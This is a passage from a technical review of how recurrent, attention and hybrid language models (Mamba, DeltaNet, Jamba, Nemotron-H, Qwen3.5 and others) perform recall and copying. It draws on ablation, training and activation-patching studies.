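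Which heads matter most for this task depends on how one measures it. Bick and colleagues also ranked all the heads in Llama by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on dictionaries of 20 entries. Neither of the two MMLU heads is among the top 50. Removing the top-ranked head, in layer 12, cut accuracy to 42%. The two experiments probably scored answers differently, and Bick and colleagues note that even a trailing space in the prompt can change which heads appear important. The pair that selects letters on MMLU is therefore part of a larger set of retrieval heads.

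Bick and colleagues used these rankings to remove up to 30 heads from several full models. Without its top 20 heads, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68.1% to 38.1% on MMLU and from 27.3% to 9.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 68.5% to 64.8% on the knowledge benchmarks. Removing 30 heads from Llamba-8B lowered its MMLU score only from 60.7% to 58.1%. They attribute Llamba's slower decline to redundancy, in which many weak heads each do part of the same job.

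There are two reasons to be cautious about this explanation. First, the ranking may have missed the important heads in Llamba. The heads ranked 11th to 50th differ in their effect by only about two percentage points, little more than the sampling error with 1,000 test questions, so many of the 30 were chosen almost at random. Second, Llamba did not decline slowly on every task. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, its perplexity rose from 4.1 to 7.4, while Llama's rose from 3.4 to 7.3 after the same number of removals.

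Bick and colleagues also report that the attention layers in a hybrid model perform most of the aggregation, and that putting attention back into one layer of a recurrent model restores part of its MMLU score.

### Segments and adjacent pairs

Gathering and aggregating broadly resembles induction. Both mechanisms first combine information from nearby tokens at one position, and later select among such positions by content. The previous-token head in the induction circuit moves a single token one position forward, whereas a gather head condenses a whole segment of variable length.

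The selection step also differs, because an induction head needs an exact repeat, while the aggregate head selects the option that fits the question, even if the two share no words. The letter the aggregate head outputs comes before the matching text, whereas an induction head copies what comes after the match. Gather and aggregate heads are therefore not evidence that a model can repeat a text word for word. Bick and colleagues leave open what role these heads play in copying.

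Bick and colleagues, however, disagree with Aryaman Arora and colleagues about how recurrent models retrieve. In the latter's small-model experiments, attention used two layers to retrieve an answer, while Mamba and DeltaNet mostly used one. Bick and colleagues find a two-layer mechanism in both kinds of model. They attribute the contradiction to the difference in set-up, since they studied pretrained language models on natural benchmarks, whereas Aryaman Arora and colleagues trained models of up to three layers on synthetic tasks. They consider synthetic tasks useful, but think such tasks can reveal mechanisms that don't carry over to language models.

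Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found an induction circuit in a pretrained 24-layer Mamba, and that circuit pairs and stores the tokens within one layer. The length of the unit may matter more. A recall pair fits inside Mamba's four-token convolution, so a single layer can pair the tokens and store the result. Option B in the example takes about five tokens, counting the letter, the full stop and the line break, and many MMLU options are much longer. Condensing these options requires a recurrence in an earlier layer. The small Mamba models that learned Associative Treecall without a convolution also switched to a two-layer arrangement.

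On this reading, both groups are right about their own tasks, and a recurrent model uses one layer or two depending on how far apart the relevant tokens are. Nobody has tested this directly. One test would be to give Falcon-Mamba multiple-choice questions with options of different lengths and check whether the gather channels become unnecessary when an option, including its letter, fits inside the convolution.

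## Why trained models use less recall than their state allows

A recurrent model might copy badly because its state is too small, or because it did not learn in training to use the state it has. If the state is too small, recall should improve only with a larger state, and the model should have little trouble when it sees the question before the text. If training is at fault, changing the learning rate, starting weights or training data should greatly improve recall without enlarging the state. A poorly trained model might also fail on tasks that need very little memory.

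Both explanations can apply to the same model. Most of the experiments below hold the state size fixed and measure how much recall improves when something else changes.

### Learning rates, width and depth

In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto used more than 3,000 training runs to test how much the learning rate affects performance on MQAR and string copying. Two-layer attention models solved MQAR over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and near their best at a few, and a coarse search like the one in *Zoology* can miss those few.

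With a finer hyperparameter search, Mamba solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width. Hyena also improved, but a one-layer Hyena still needed a width of 1,024 for sequences of 256 tokens, while Mamba needed only 64. Poor tuning therefore explains much of Mamba's apparent weakness on this task, but less of Hyena's.

The shape of the model also matters. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained four models on the copying task of Jelassi and colleagues:

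| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with RoPE | 12 | 1,024 | 150 | 100 |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 | 0 |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 | 16 |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 | 100 |

Total state size cannot explain the last two rows if both models kept the same number of state entries per channel, because the model that scored 16% would then have had about 45% more state than the one that scored 100%. However, each layer of the wider model had a state 1.4 times as large, which would help if a single layer does most of the copying.

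Studies disagree on whether Mamba needs its short convolution for recall. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a one-layer Mamba still scored 98% on MQAR without the convolution, whereas Aryaman Arora and colleagues found that Mamba could not learn their recall task without it. The two studies used different numbers of pairs and queries, and either study's learning rates could have affected the result. The convolution clearly helps attention. When Okpekpe and Orvieto added one to the keys or the values of a one-layer attention model, its score rose from 2% to 99%.

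At widths up to 256, DeltaNet tolerated different learning rates almost as well as attention did. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that Mamba's sensitivity to the learning rate comes from decay, which DeltaNet lacks. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the final error, and when the state decays at each step, an early token's effect on a late prediction becomes too small to learn from. They did not test this explanation directly, and they note that all their tasks are synthetic.

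In Transformers, a sudden change in loss accompanies induction heads. In the same study, one-layer attention showed such a change without becoming more accurate, and Mamba showed one while learning the task. A jump in the loss is therefore a poor way to detect an induction mechanism.

### Starting Mamba as linear attention

If decay makes recall hard to learn, a model that starts with almost no decay should learn it more easily. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (Trockman, Harutyunyan et al., 2024) tested this by changing Mamba's initial weights, which training could then adjust freely.

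When the decay factors and step sizes are close to 1, the weight from position $i$ to position $j$ in Mamba's hidden attention matrix becomes approximately

$$\alpha_{ij} \approx x_i^\top W_C^\top W_B\, x_j$$

where $W_C$ and $W_B$ are the matrices that compute queries and keys from the input. This is plain linear attention. The full method has four parts:

| Component | Starting value | Effect at the start of training |
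|---|---|---|
| Decay factors | close to 1 | The state keeps early tokens |
| Step sizes | close to 1 | The layer writes every token at similar strength |
| Query weights | average of $W_B$ and a random matrix | Each position reads from positions with similar vectors |
| Convolution | identity | Each position passes on only its own token |

In Mamba, only changing the decay had a significant effect, and the identity convolution seemed to do some harm. In Mamba-2, reducing the decay and matching the queries to the keys both helped, but adding the identity convolution helped much more.

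With the new initialisation, a Mamba-2 model with a state dimension of 32 copied about as well beyond its training length as a model with the standard initialisation and a state dimension of 512. The standard model had trouble learning to copy strings of 1,000 tokens, while the modified one could learn to copy strings of about 4,000. On MQAR, the limit rose from sequences of about 900 tokens to 1,800 or more. Enlarging the state clearly improved copying beyond the training length under the new initialisation, but barely did under the standard one, where the model had not learned to use its state.

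These results are better evidence about trainability than about induction. The argument for matching queries to keys assumes that earlier layers mark each token with its position, so the model can find the next token to copy by counting. Such a model would copy strings without pairing tokens or looking anything up by content. The improvement on MQAR is more relevant to induction, because that task requires lookup by content. The modified models often generalised to strings twice the training length, but not to much longer ones.

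A pretrained model can contain layers well suited to copying even if it copies poorly as a whole. Trockman and colleagues took one layer at a time from a pretrained 48-layer Mamba and used its weights to initialize every layer of a new 12-layer model. Some layers made copying much easier to learn, especially layer 31, which had almost no decay and whose query and key weights were similar to each other.

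### What language models learn from ordinary text

Lindqvist and Orvieto asked how much recall recurrent models learn from standard language-model training. They trained models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of educational web text, with a context of 4,096 tokens. One model used softmax attention, and each of the others used one of four recurrent update rules in the same overall architecture.

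They then measured prediction loss on 16 million new tokens. Recall hits, the rare token pairs that repeat within a text, made up 1.7% of these tokens, compared with 6.4% in *Zoology*. Much of the difference comes from the choice of text. With *Zoology*'s tokenizer, the rate was 2.4% on the web text and 4.3% on a public subset of the Pile.

The table gives the softmax model's loss in nats and each recurrent model's difference from it, where a positive number means a higher loss. The last two rows cover the second mention of a rare token at least 512 tokens after the first.

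| Tokens | Softmax | DeltaNet | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not recall hits | 2.39 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| All recall hits | 0.89 | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| Recall hits, 512 or more tokens back | 1.45 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| Second mention, different preceding token | 5.36 | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
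| Second mention, same preceding token | 2.41 | +0.66 | +0.85 | +0.63 | +0.52 |

Comparing the last two rows nearly isolates what an induction head does. In both, the token has occurred before, so a model can improve its prediction by making every earlier word more likely. Only in the last row can it also use the preceding token to find the right place to copy from. The recurrent models trail by at most 0.20 nats without this cue and by 0.52 to 0.85 nats with it, so they are particularly weak at finding a distant match and copying what followed it.

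If DeltaNet matched softmax attention on every recall hit, its average loss would fall by only about 0.003 nats, because hits are rare. Small improvements on the other 98% of tokens can lower the loss much more. But softmax attention learned recall from the same text, so rarity is only part of the explanation. This kind of lookup must also be harder for the recurrent models to learn or carry out.

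### Asking a question and supplying an exact cue

A benchmark can hide this weakness if its questions do not repeat the wording of the text. On four question-answering benchmarks, the softmax and recurrent models scored similarly on average. Lindqvist and Orvieto then replaced each question with the four words just before the answer in the document. For a question about who played the Goblin King in the film *Labyrinth*, the new prompt was "Goblin King (played by", and the answer was David Bowie.

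A model may know that answer from training, so they also replaced every occurrence of the right answer in the documents with a random substitute, such as "Syrup Check", and counted how often the model gave the substitute. On TriviaQA, the softmax attention model did so for 16.4% of the original questions and the Kimi Delta Attention model for 14.4%. With the four-word cue, these rates rose to 73.8% and 60.3%.

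The two models scored about the same on the original questions, but both often failed to use the edited document, and gave the original answer about as often as they did with no document. When the prompt repeated the document's wording, both retrieved far more, and the softmax model did better than the other. The similar scores on the original questions therefore don't show that the two models retrieve equally well.

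The difference was larger on benchmarks with longer documents. The table gives the percentage of substituted answers each model reproduced and each benchmark's average input length. In SWDE and FDA, models must extract particular facts from web pages and regulatory documents, respectively.

| Benchmark | Tokens | Softmax, original prompt | Softmax, four-word cue | Kimi, original prompt | Kimi, four-word cue |
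|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 309 | 7.0 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 38.8 |
| TriviaQA | 346 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 14.4 | 60.3 |
| SWDE | 1,302 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 11.2 | 25.3 |
| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 9.0 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 12.1 |
| FDA | 2,271 | 52.0 | 71.2 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

When given the cue, Kimi Delta Attention reached more than 70% of the softmax score on the two shortest benchmarks but less than 10% on FDA. This pattern fits the larger losses at long distances, though length may not be the only cause, because the benchmarks also differ in subject and answer format.

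### Training directly on copying

Weak recall at long distances could still mean that the state is too small. To test this, Lindqvist and Orvieto gave the pretrained models a passage followed by a second copy of it. At each step, the model received the correct preceding tokens and had to predict the next one. They used DeltaNet to represent the recurrent models.

When a 2,048-token passage was repeated, softmax attention predicted 95.4% of the second copy correctly and DeltaNet predicted 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50% by predicting ordinary English, roughly the same as it scored without the first copy.

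Training DeltaNet on the copying task raised its accuracy at 4,096 tokens to 99.8% without enlarging its state, so the original failure at that length was not due to a lack of memory. After further training on longer passages, it reached 98% at 16,384 tokens. These results don't show whether the pretrained model already had a copying mechanism it rarely used or learned one during this training.

The trained model's accuracy at predicting text without an earlier copy fell from 49.4% to 22.4%, so training on copying alone is not a practical way to produce a language model.

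### Repeated sentences and a reweighted loss

Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for a smaller change that would improve recall and preserve most of the model's other abilities. One method copies passages averaging 64 tokens to later points in the same training text. When about 10% of the text was copied, recall hits rose from 1.7% to 2.86% of tokens.

The other method gives more weight to tokens that are easier to predict with a long context. During training, the model predicts each token $y_i$ once with the full context and once with a window of at most 512 tokens. Let $g_i$ be the gain in log-probability from the full context:

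$$g_i = \log p_{\text{full}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{short}}(y_i)$$

$$w_i = \begin{cases}\min(e^{g_i},\,5) & \text{if } g_i > 1\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A token counts four times as much as usual if the longer context raises its probability from 10% to 40%, but its weight stays at 1 if the probability rises only to 20%. The weight also stays at 1 when the short window contains fewer than 128 earlier tokens, because almost any extra context would help there. The method cannot emphasise a distant cue that the model has not yet begun to use.

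In most experiments, they applied these methods only during the last 20% of training. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Extraction" is the average over SWDE and FDA, and "Questions" covers the four question-answering benchmarks. Perplexity is averaged over two language-modelling tests, LAMBADA and WikiText, and lower is better.

| Model and training | Extraction | Questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
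| Kimi, standard | 21.0 | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Kimi, repeated sentences | 31.1 | 30.7 | 28.2 |
| Kimi, reweighted loss | 29.5 | 35.2 | 29.2 |
| Kimi, both | 39.1 | 35.1 | 29.7 |
| Kimi, both throughout training | 48.9 | 36.2 | 29.6 |
| Softmax, standard | 52.1 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Softmax, both | 65.4 | 36.1 | 32.8 |

Repetition mainly improved extraction, where the prompts resemble the text, while reweighting also improved question answering. Using both methods throughout training brought Kimi Delta Attention close to the standard softmax model on extraction but raised perplexity by 1.8 points. Across the four recurrent models, using both at the end of training improved extraction by 18.5 percentage points and question answering by 5.2, and raised perplexity by 2.0. Each training variant was run once, so small differences between them mean little.

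Giving recall hits five times their usual weight worked less well, scoring 23.6% on extraction and 31.8% on questions. Getting better at predicting repeated word pairs evidently does not fully carry over to answering questions about a document.

The improvements were also unreliable on tests that hide a number in a long text. With a standard prompt and 4,096 tokens, sentence repetition reduced Gated DeltaNet's accuracy on one such test from 48% to 21%. Using both methods reduced it from 72% to 4% when the prompt ended in a colon, but raised it from 62% to 88% when the prompt repeated the exact words before the number. Per-token accuracy changed much less, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. So the model may store the number but fail to produce it when the prompt changes slightly.

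In *Birdie*, Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024) improved recall in recurrent models with 1.4 billion parameters by changing their pretraining. They mixed ordinary text prediction with tasks such as copying, filling gaps and restoring shuffled text, and adjusted the mixture during training. They also let the models read the prompt in both directions. They then briefly trained all the models on phone books. Given books of 750 to 800 entries, the recurrent models with the new pretraining found a single number with 100% accuracy, while those pretrained only to predict the next token did poorly. The models with the new pretraining still became less accurate as the number of requested entries rose to 32.

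Part of the benefit on some tasks came from reading in both directions. On SQuAD, the recurrent model Hawk answered correctly 16.6% of the time after standard training, 27.2% with the new tasks, and 55.8% with two-way reading as well. Like putting the question first, two-way reading reduces how much the model must store, so these gains reflect both better training and an easier memory problem. A simpler recurrent model trained on a fixed mixture of the same tasks did not learn phone-book retrieval, so adding copying examples to pretraining is not always enough.

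### When the question comes first

In the n-gram tests of Jelassi and colleagues, small recurrent models did well when the query came before the text. But Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) showed in *Beyond State Capacity* that two large pretrained Mamba-2 models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, still have trouble with this order. The prompt named a person and then gave a phone book, and the model had to return that person's number. Accuracy fell as the phone book grew, although the model had to remember only one ten-digit number.

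Placing the word "target" before the right entry substantially improved accuracy, and more than doubled it for one model on long phone books. The word marks the entry as important when the model reads it, without adding any information about the number.

Yarden and colleagues traced the effect to the step size, which controls how strongly a layer writes each token into its state. When they ran the model on an unmarked book but gave the ten digits of the right number their step sizes from a run on the marked book, accuracy rose almost to the marked level. The reverse swap lowered it to the unmarked level. Multiplying the step sizes of these digits by a large enough constant made accuracy nearly perfect.

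These interventions are strong causal evidence that the model fails to store the number firmly enough, although its state has room for it. But they rely on the experimenter knowing where the answer is. In normal use, the model has to recognise the name itself, early enough to affect what its layers store.

The model seems to identify the right entry too late. Using simple classifiers, Yarden and colleagues could tell from a token's vector whether it belonged to the right entry after one or two layers if the entry was marked, but only after nearly ten if it was not. The information reached the step sizes several layers later. By then, the text had passed through many of the layers where changing the step sizes would have improved recall. This delay could be a limit of the architecture, since each layer's step sizes depend only on what earlier layers have computed, or training could teach the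 model to match names sooner. The experiments changed activations in trained models, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

### How much of the gap training explains

After the combined treatment, all four of Lindqvist and Orvieto's recurrent models had a slightly lower loss on distant recall hits than the standard softmax model. Training appears to account for the whole gap in this comparison, but the softmax model with the same training is a fairer baseline because the treatment also improved softmax attention.

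The table gives the remaining difference in loss, in nats, on recall hits at least 512 tokens back.

| Recurrent model | Both with standard training | Both with the combined treatment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.46 | 0.32 | 30% |
| Gated linear attention | 0.56 | 0.34 | 40% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.39 | 0.28 | 29% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 0.33 | 0.22 | 34% |

About a third of the gap between architectures disappeared. Longer treatment might reduce the gap further, since Kimi Delta Attention gained almost ten more points on extraction when the treatment lasted throughout training, but no softmax model was treated for that long for comparison.

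A shortage of space in the state probably doesn't explain the remaining gap by itself, because a single layer of this size can learn to copy most of a 4,096-token string and the models have 20 layers. However, a language model also needs its state for grammar, topic and other information that helps it predict text. The models got worse at ordinary prediction after copy training, which suggests that these uses compete somewhat, but they could be competing for the model's weights instead of its state. Softmax attention may also be better at picking out one match among many.

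Training can bring these models' recall closer to what their states can hold, but it provably cannot let a fixed-size state reproduce arbitrarily long random text. When pretrained models fail within a few thousand tokens, the evidence points more to poor use of the state than to a lack of capacity. Capacity must matter more as the text grows longer and less predictable, especially when the question comes after the text. Training language models with several state sizes on the same recall-heavy text would help show where capacity becomes the constraint, because a larger state should improve recall only there.

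## How hybrid models divide copying between attention and recurrence

In principle, one attention layer is enough for a hybrid model to search the whole text, but the architecture alone does not determine which layers do the copying. The recurrent layers might recall pairs as they do in a purely recurrent model, or the attention layers might learn to do all of it.

Researchers have tested how hybrid models divide copying between attention and recurrence by removing components, replacing them, and swapping their memories between prompts. Across these tests, attention does most of the exact lookup, but results differ on whether the recurrent state can also look up a stored fact.

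### Three layouts

Most hybrids interleave recurrent and attention layers. Jamba-Mini-1.6, which Michalak and Abreu (2025) examined in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, has 32 layers in groups of eight. Each group has three Mamba layers, then one attention layer, then four more Mamba layers. Of the 52 layers in Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B, 24 are Mamba-2 layers, four are attention layers and the rest process each position separately. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and six attention layers. RecurrentGemma has two recurrent layers for each attention layer, and its attention reaches back only 2,048 tokens.

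Falcon-H1 instead runs Mamba-2 and attention in parallel in every layer, so every layer needs a KV cache. The two components receive the same input, and the layer adds their outputs.

Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, but its attention layers share only two sets of weights. Sharing weights saves parameters but does not reduce cache memory, because each use of a shared layer processes different vectors and needs its own stored keys and values.

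Dao and Gu, who introduced Mamba-2, suggested that such mixtures work because the recurrent layers do the general processing, while attention retrieves earlier tokens that the recurrent state would otherwise have to hold. Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, who introduced Jamba in 2024, reported induction heads in the attention layers of a hybrid. When a prompt contained labelled examples, these heads attended to the earlier labels just before the model produced a new one. An induction head would do the same, because the same text comes before every label. But an attention pattern does not show whether the model depends on these heads, or what the recurrent layers contribute.

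### Removing attention

Michalak and Abreu tested this dependence in Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two RecurrentGemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They hid a fact in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated text and asked the models to retrieve it. When they zeroed the output of every attention head while the models generated their answers, all three scored 0%. Attention had worked normally while the models read the prompt, so their recurrent states were intact. Presenting the text and the question twice, which reduces how much a recurrent model has to remember, did not help.

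Jamba's performance on other tasks suggests that zeroing all attention did not simply break the models. Without any attention, Jamba lost about 42 points on MMLU, where it has to find information in its prompt, but only about 7 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests with short inputs.

The models needed only some of their attention heads for retrieval. Michalak and Abreu kept the heads with the most concentrated attention in each layer and zeroed the others. With five of the 32 heads in each attention layer, or about 15%, Jamba still retrieved almost perfectly and scored about six points lower on MMLU. With fewer heads, its retrieval collapsed. Michalak and Abreu put the point of collapse at six heads in one passage and four in another, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Zani, Michalak and Abreu had earlier found that a small subset of heads was also enough in RecurrentGemma-2B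 (*Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval in Hybrid Foundation Models*, 2025).

Michalak and Abreu changed which tokens attention could read in the same small RecurrentGemma. The unmodified model scored 50.3%. Accuracy fell to 3.7% when attention could not read the hidden fact during the answer, and rose to 85.7% when it could read only that fact. Accuracy was also 3.7% when the attention weight was spread evenly over the fact's tokens, so attending to the right sentence is not enough. The heads probably have to pick out a particular token at each step, as an induction head does.

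Michalak and Abreu also turned attention off while the model read the prompt and on while it answered. Accuracy was 68.8%, higher than in the unmodified model, so the recurrent layers had evidently prepared the tokens well enough for attention to search them later. This would fit a circuit in which recurrence replaces the previous-token head. However, when they zeroed some of the heads during both reading and answering, accuracy fell to about 20%, even if they kept most heads. Removing only some heads may disturb the model in ways that removing all of them during reading does not.

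### What happens to ordinary prediction

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed each component in turn from the smallest Qwen3.5 model and a Falcon-H1 model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Model | Condition | MMLU (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Intact | 48.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Attention removed | 21.4 | 625 |
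| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Recurrence removed | 25.0 | 268,337 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Intact | 56.8 | 5.6 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Attention removed | 22.8 | 17.7 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Recurrence removed | 22.4 | 295 |

Removing either attention or recurrence drops both models to about chance (25%) on MMLU, so accuracy cannot distinguish what the two components do. Perplexity rises much more without recurrence than without attention. This would be expected if attention mainly supplied exact retrieval, since only a small share of ordinary tokens depends on retrieval.

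The Falcon-H1 comparison is more informative because every layer keeps its feed-forward block and loses only one of its two branches. In Qwen3.5, removing recurrence skips three times as many layers as removing attention, and each skipped layer also loses its feed-forward block.

Borobia and colleagues also ran five trials in which they removed six random layers from Qwen3.5, as many as it has attention layers. Perplexity averaged about 350 in four of the trials, so removing attention did more damage than most random choices. Their inference that removing attention does less damage than removing layers at random is based on the five-trial average of 41,154, nearly all of which comes from one trial that removed the model's first layer and reached 204,370.

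These experiments measure how much a model's performance on a whole benchmark depends on each component, but they don't isolate copying. Bick and colleagues made a much narrower change in Zamba2-7B, disabling only aggregate heads. At the last position of the prompt, they stopped nine attention heads in layers 47 and 59 from reading earlier tokens. The heads still worked at every other position, and the Mamba-2 layers were unchanged.

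MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the average on tests of knowledge and common sense stayed at about 70%. Nine heads therefore accounted for about three quarters of the model's above-chance MMLU accuracy. The Mamba-2 layers did not make up for the loss, although pure Mamba-2 models can learn to aggregate. The experiment does not test the gather step, which recurrent layers may perform.

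### Adding one attention layer to a recurrent model

Bick and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. For each attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a Mamba-2 copy to produce the same output as the original when given the same input. They trained the copies separately and then assembled them into a complete model.

The assembled model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. The researchers then put Llama's original layers back one at a time, with no further training. Most replacements made little difference to the MMLU score or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%.

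Layer 17 contains the aggregate head identified earlier in Llama. Restoring that attention head alone raised the score to 44%, recovering about a third of the loss, and restoring a second head from the same layer raised it to 50%, recovering half. Restoring layer 16, which contains the matching gather head, brought no comparable benefit. The Mamba-2 copy probably condensed the options well enough but was worse at choosing among them.

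The experiment is good evidence that a recurrent layer has difficulty imitating an aggregate head. It is weaker evidence about the best place for attention in a new model, because the copied layers divide functions as Llama does, and the same function might develop in a different layer of a hybrid trained from the start. The other half of the loss also remains unexplained. Small errors could accumulate across the 32 separately trained layers, and replacing any single layer would not fix that.

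### Keeping one memory and discarding the other

Removing a layer's output removes its processing of the current token as well as its memory of earlier ones. To separate the two, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) split each prompt into a context and a question in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. The model processed the context normally, filling both its KV cache and its recurrent state. They then deleted one of the two and ran the question through all the layers.

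The four tasks were to look up a value in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, return the item at a given position in a short list, answer in a requested language, and keep up a persona such as a pirate. The table gives scores in percent for the two main models.

| Model | Task | Both memories | KV cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Dictionary | 100 | 89 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | List position | 100 | 98 | 0 |
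| Qwen3.5-4B | Language | 97 | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Persona | 69 | 14 | 49 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Dictionary | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | List position | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Language | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Persona | 71 | 6 | 28 |

Exact retrieval kept 64% to 98% of its accuracy with only the KV cache and fell to zero with only the recurrent state. Responding in the requested language showed the opposite pattern. With only the KV cache, a larger Qwen3.5 model could usually name the language it was supposed to use but almost never used it.

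Across nine hybrids, the highest retrieval score with only the recurrent state was 2%. The division between attention and recurrence was less clear for language and persona. In the largest Falcon-H1 (34 billion parameters), the recurrent state alone preserved the language in 41% of cases, compared with 25% for the KV cache alone, but the KV cache preserved the persona better.

Afendulev and colleagues found that many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state when the model processes several new tokens at once, a fault that could have produced the same zeros. They checked in every model that the restored state changed the output, so this fault does not explain the result.

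Deleting a memory creates a situation that never occurs in normal use. To reduce this problem, Afendulev and colleagues combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another, where each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. The answer took its value from the dictionary in the KV cache and its language from the recurrent state. In Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, both the value and the language were right in at least 99% of cases. In all nine models, the value came from the KV cache in practically every case.

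The recurrent state retains some information about individual words, but it seems to preserve their topic better than their identity. Afendulev and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B lists of words and asked whether a particular word was among them. With only the recurrent state, the model answered yes for 98% of listed words and 10% of unrelated words that were not listed. But it also answered yes for 87% of unlisted words closely associated with the list, such as "sleep" after "bed", "pillow" and "dream".

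This makes the score of zero on list positions somewhat surprising. The lists had 4 to 10 items, so a model that remembered the items but not their order could guess correctly 10% to 25% of the time. Either the state does not preserve the words precisely enough for the model to reproduce them, or losing the KV cache also disrupts how the model produces an answer. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that such disruption could explain part of the collapse, but they conclude that the recurrent state does not serve as an addressable memory, from which the model could retrieve a particular item by its cue.

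### A question that needs two lookups

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied questions that do not contain the cue needed to look up the answer. For example, a prompt states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office, and then asks where the ball is. The model has to work out "Alice" before it can find "office". Kale and colleagues use the term "key" for this intermediate result, which serves as the cue for the second lookup.

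One experiment used activation patching to find where the model computes the cue and where it turns the cue into an answer. The vector at the last token of one prompt (the donor) was copied into a second prompt (the recipient) at the same layer. In the donor, the fact about Alice is in row 14 of the list. In the recipient, Alice is in the garden, Carol is in the hall, and Bob is in the kitchen, with the fact about Bob in row 14. The recipient's question is about a pen. The model's answer to it after patching depends on what the copied vector contains.

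| If the vector contains | The recipient should favour |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | office |
| The computed cue, Alice | garden |
| The position, row 14 | kitchen |

None of the three explanations predicts "hall", so it serves as a baseline. A transplant that raises the scores of all places equally is not evidence for any of them.

In Nemotron-H-8B, the effect of the cue was largest just before layer 40, the model's last attention layer. On a version of the task with codes and numbers instead of people and rooms, a transplant there multiplied the odds of the answer that the cue predicts by about 3.1 relative to the baseline, and the odds of the answer that the position predicts by about 1.4. So the vector mainly contained the cue, with some information about position. When Kale and colleagues made the transplant just after layer 40, the cue no longer had an advantage and the donor's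 finished answer dominated.

Repeating the transplant at every layer shows how much each layer contributes to this conversion. A layer contributes if the donor's answer gains more from a transplant after it than from one before it. In Nemotron-H-8B, attention layers accounted for 95% of the total gain, although they make up only four of the 28 token-mixing layers. Most of this came from two of those four. In the other alternating hybrids, attention accounted for at least 88% of the gain.

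The recurrent layers help carry the cue to the point where attention uses it. Kale and colleagues ran a donor prompt whose cue was Alice, but replaced the outputs of three recurrent layers with those from a matching prompt whose cue was Bob. When they transplanted from this run in Nemotron-H, the lookup for Alice kept only 10% of its normal strength. It kept 72% when they replaced three other recurrent layers instead. The lookup for Bob rose to about 30% of normal in both cases, so the cue is spread over many layers. In Granite-H, an IBM hybrid, a single recurrent layer accounted for most of the effect.

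Heads in layer 40 of Nemotron-H perform the lookup. Eight of the layer's 32 heads reproduced almost the entire effect of the transplant, and holding all 32 at their original outputs removed it. Giving the heads their outputs from the donor prompt also removed most of the effect, which shows that they find the answer among the recipient's own facts.

This is close to the second half of an induction circuit, except that the cue is the result of an earlier lookup rather than the current token.

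### A second lookup after the last attention layer

In Nemotron-H-8B, five Mamba-2 layers follow the last attention layer. They cannot pass anything back to attention, so any lookup they perform must use their own recurrent states. Kale and colleagues tested this by changing the contents of those states.

They ran the model on a prompt in which Alice owned the ball and was in the garden, while Bob was in the kitchen. At the last token, they replaced the states of the five layers with states from a different prompt. In one run, this prompt had the same facts about Alice and Bob, and in the other, the two had swapped places. Everything else stayed the same, including the KV cache and the vector entering the five layers.

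The exchange raised the odds of "kitchen" relative to "garden" in all 200 stories, by a factor of 2.7 on average. The table gives this factor for seven hybrids.

| Model | Recurrent layers after the last attention layer | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | × 2.7 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | × 1.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | × 1.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 4 | × 1.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 4 | none |
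| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | none |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 | none |

Further tests in Nemotron-H support a lookup by cue. Swapping two people the question was not about changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. When Kale and colleagues also rearranged the facts so that cue and position predicted different answers, the model's preference mainly followed the cue.

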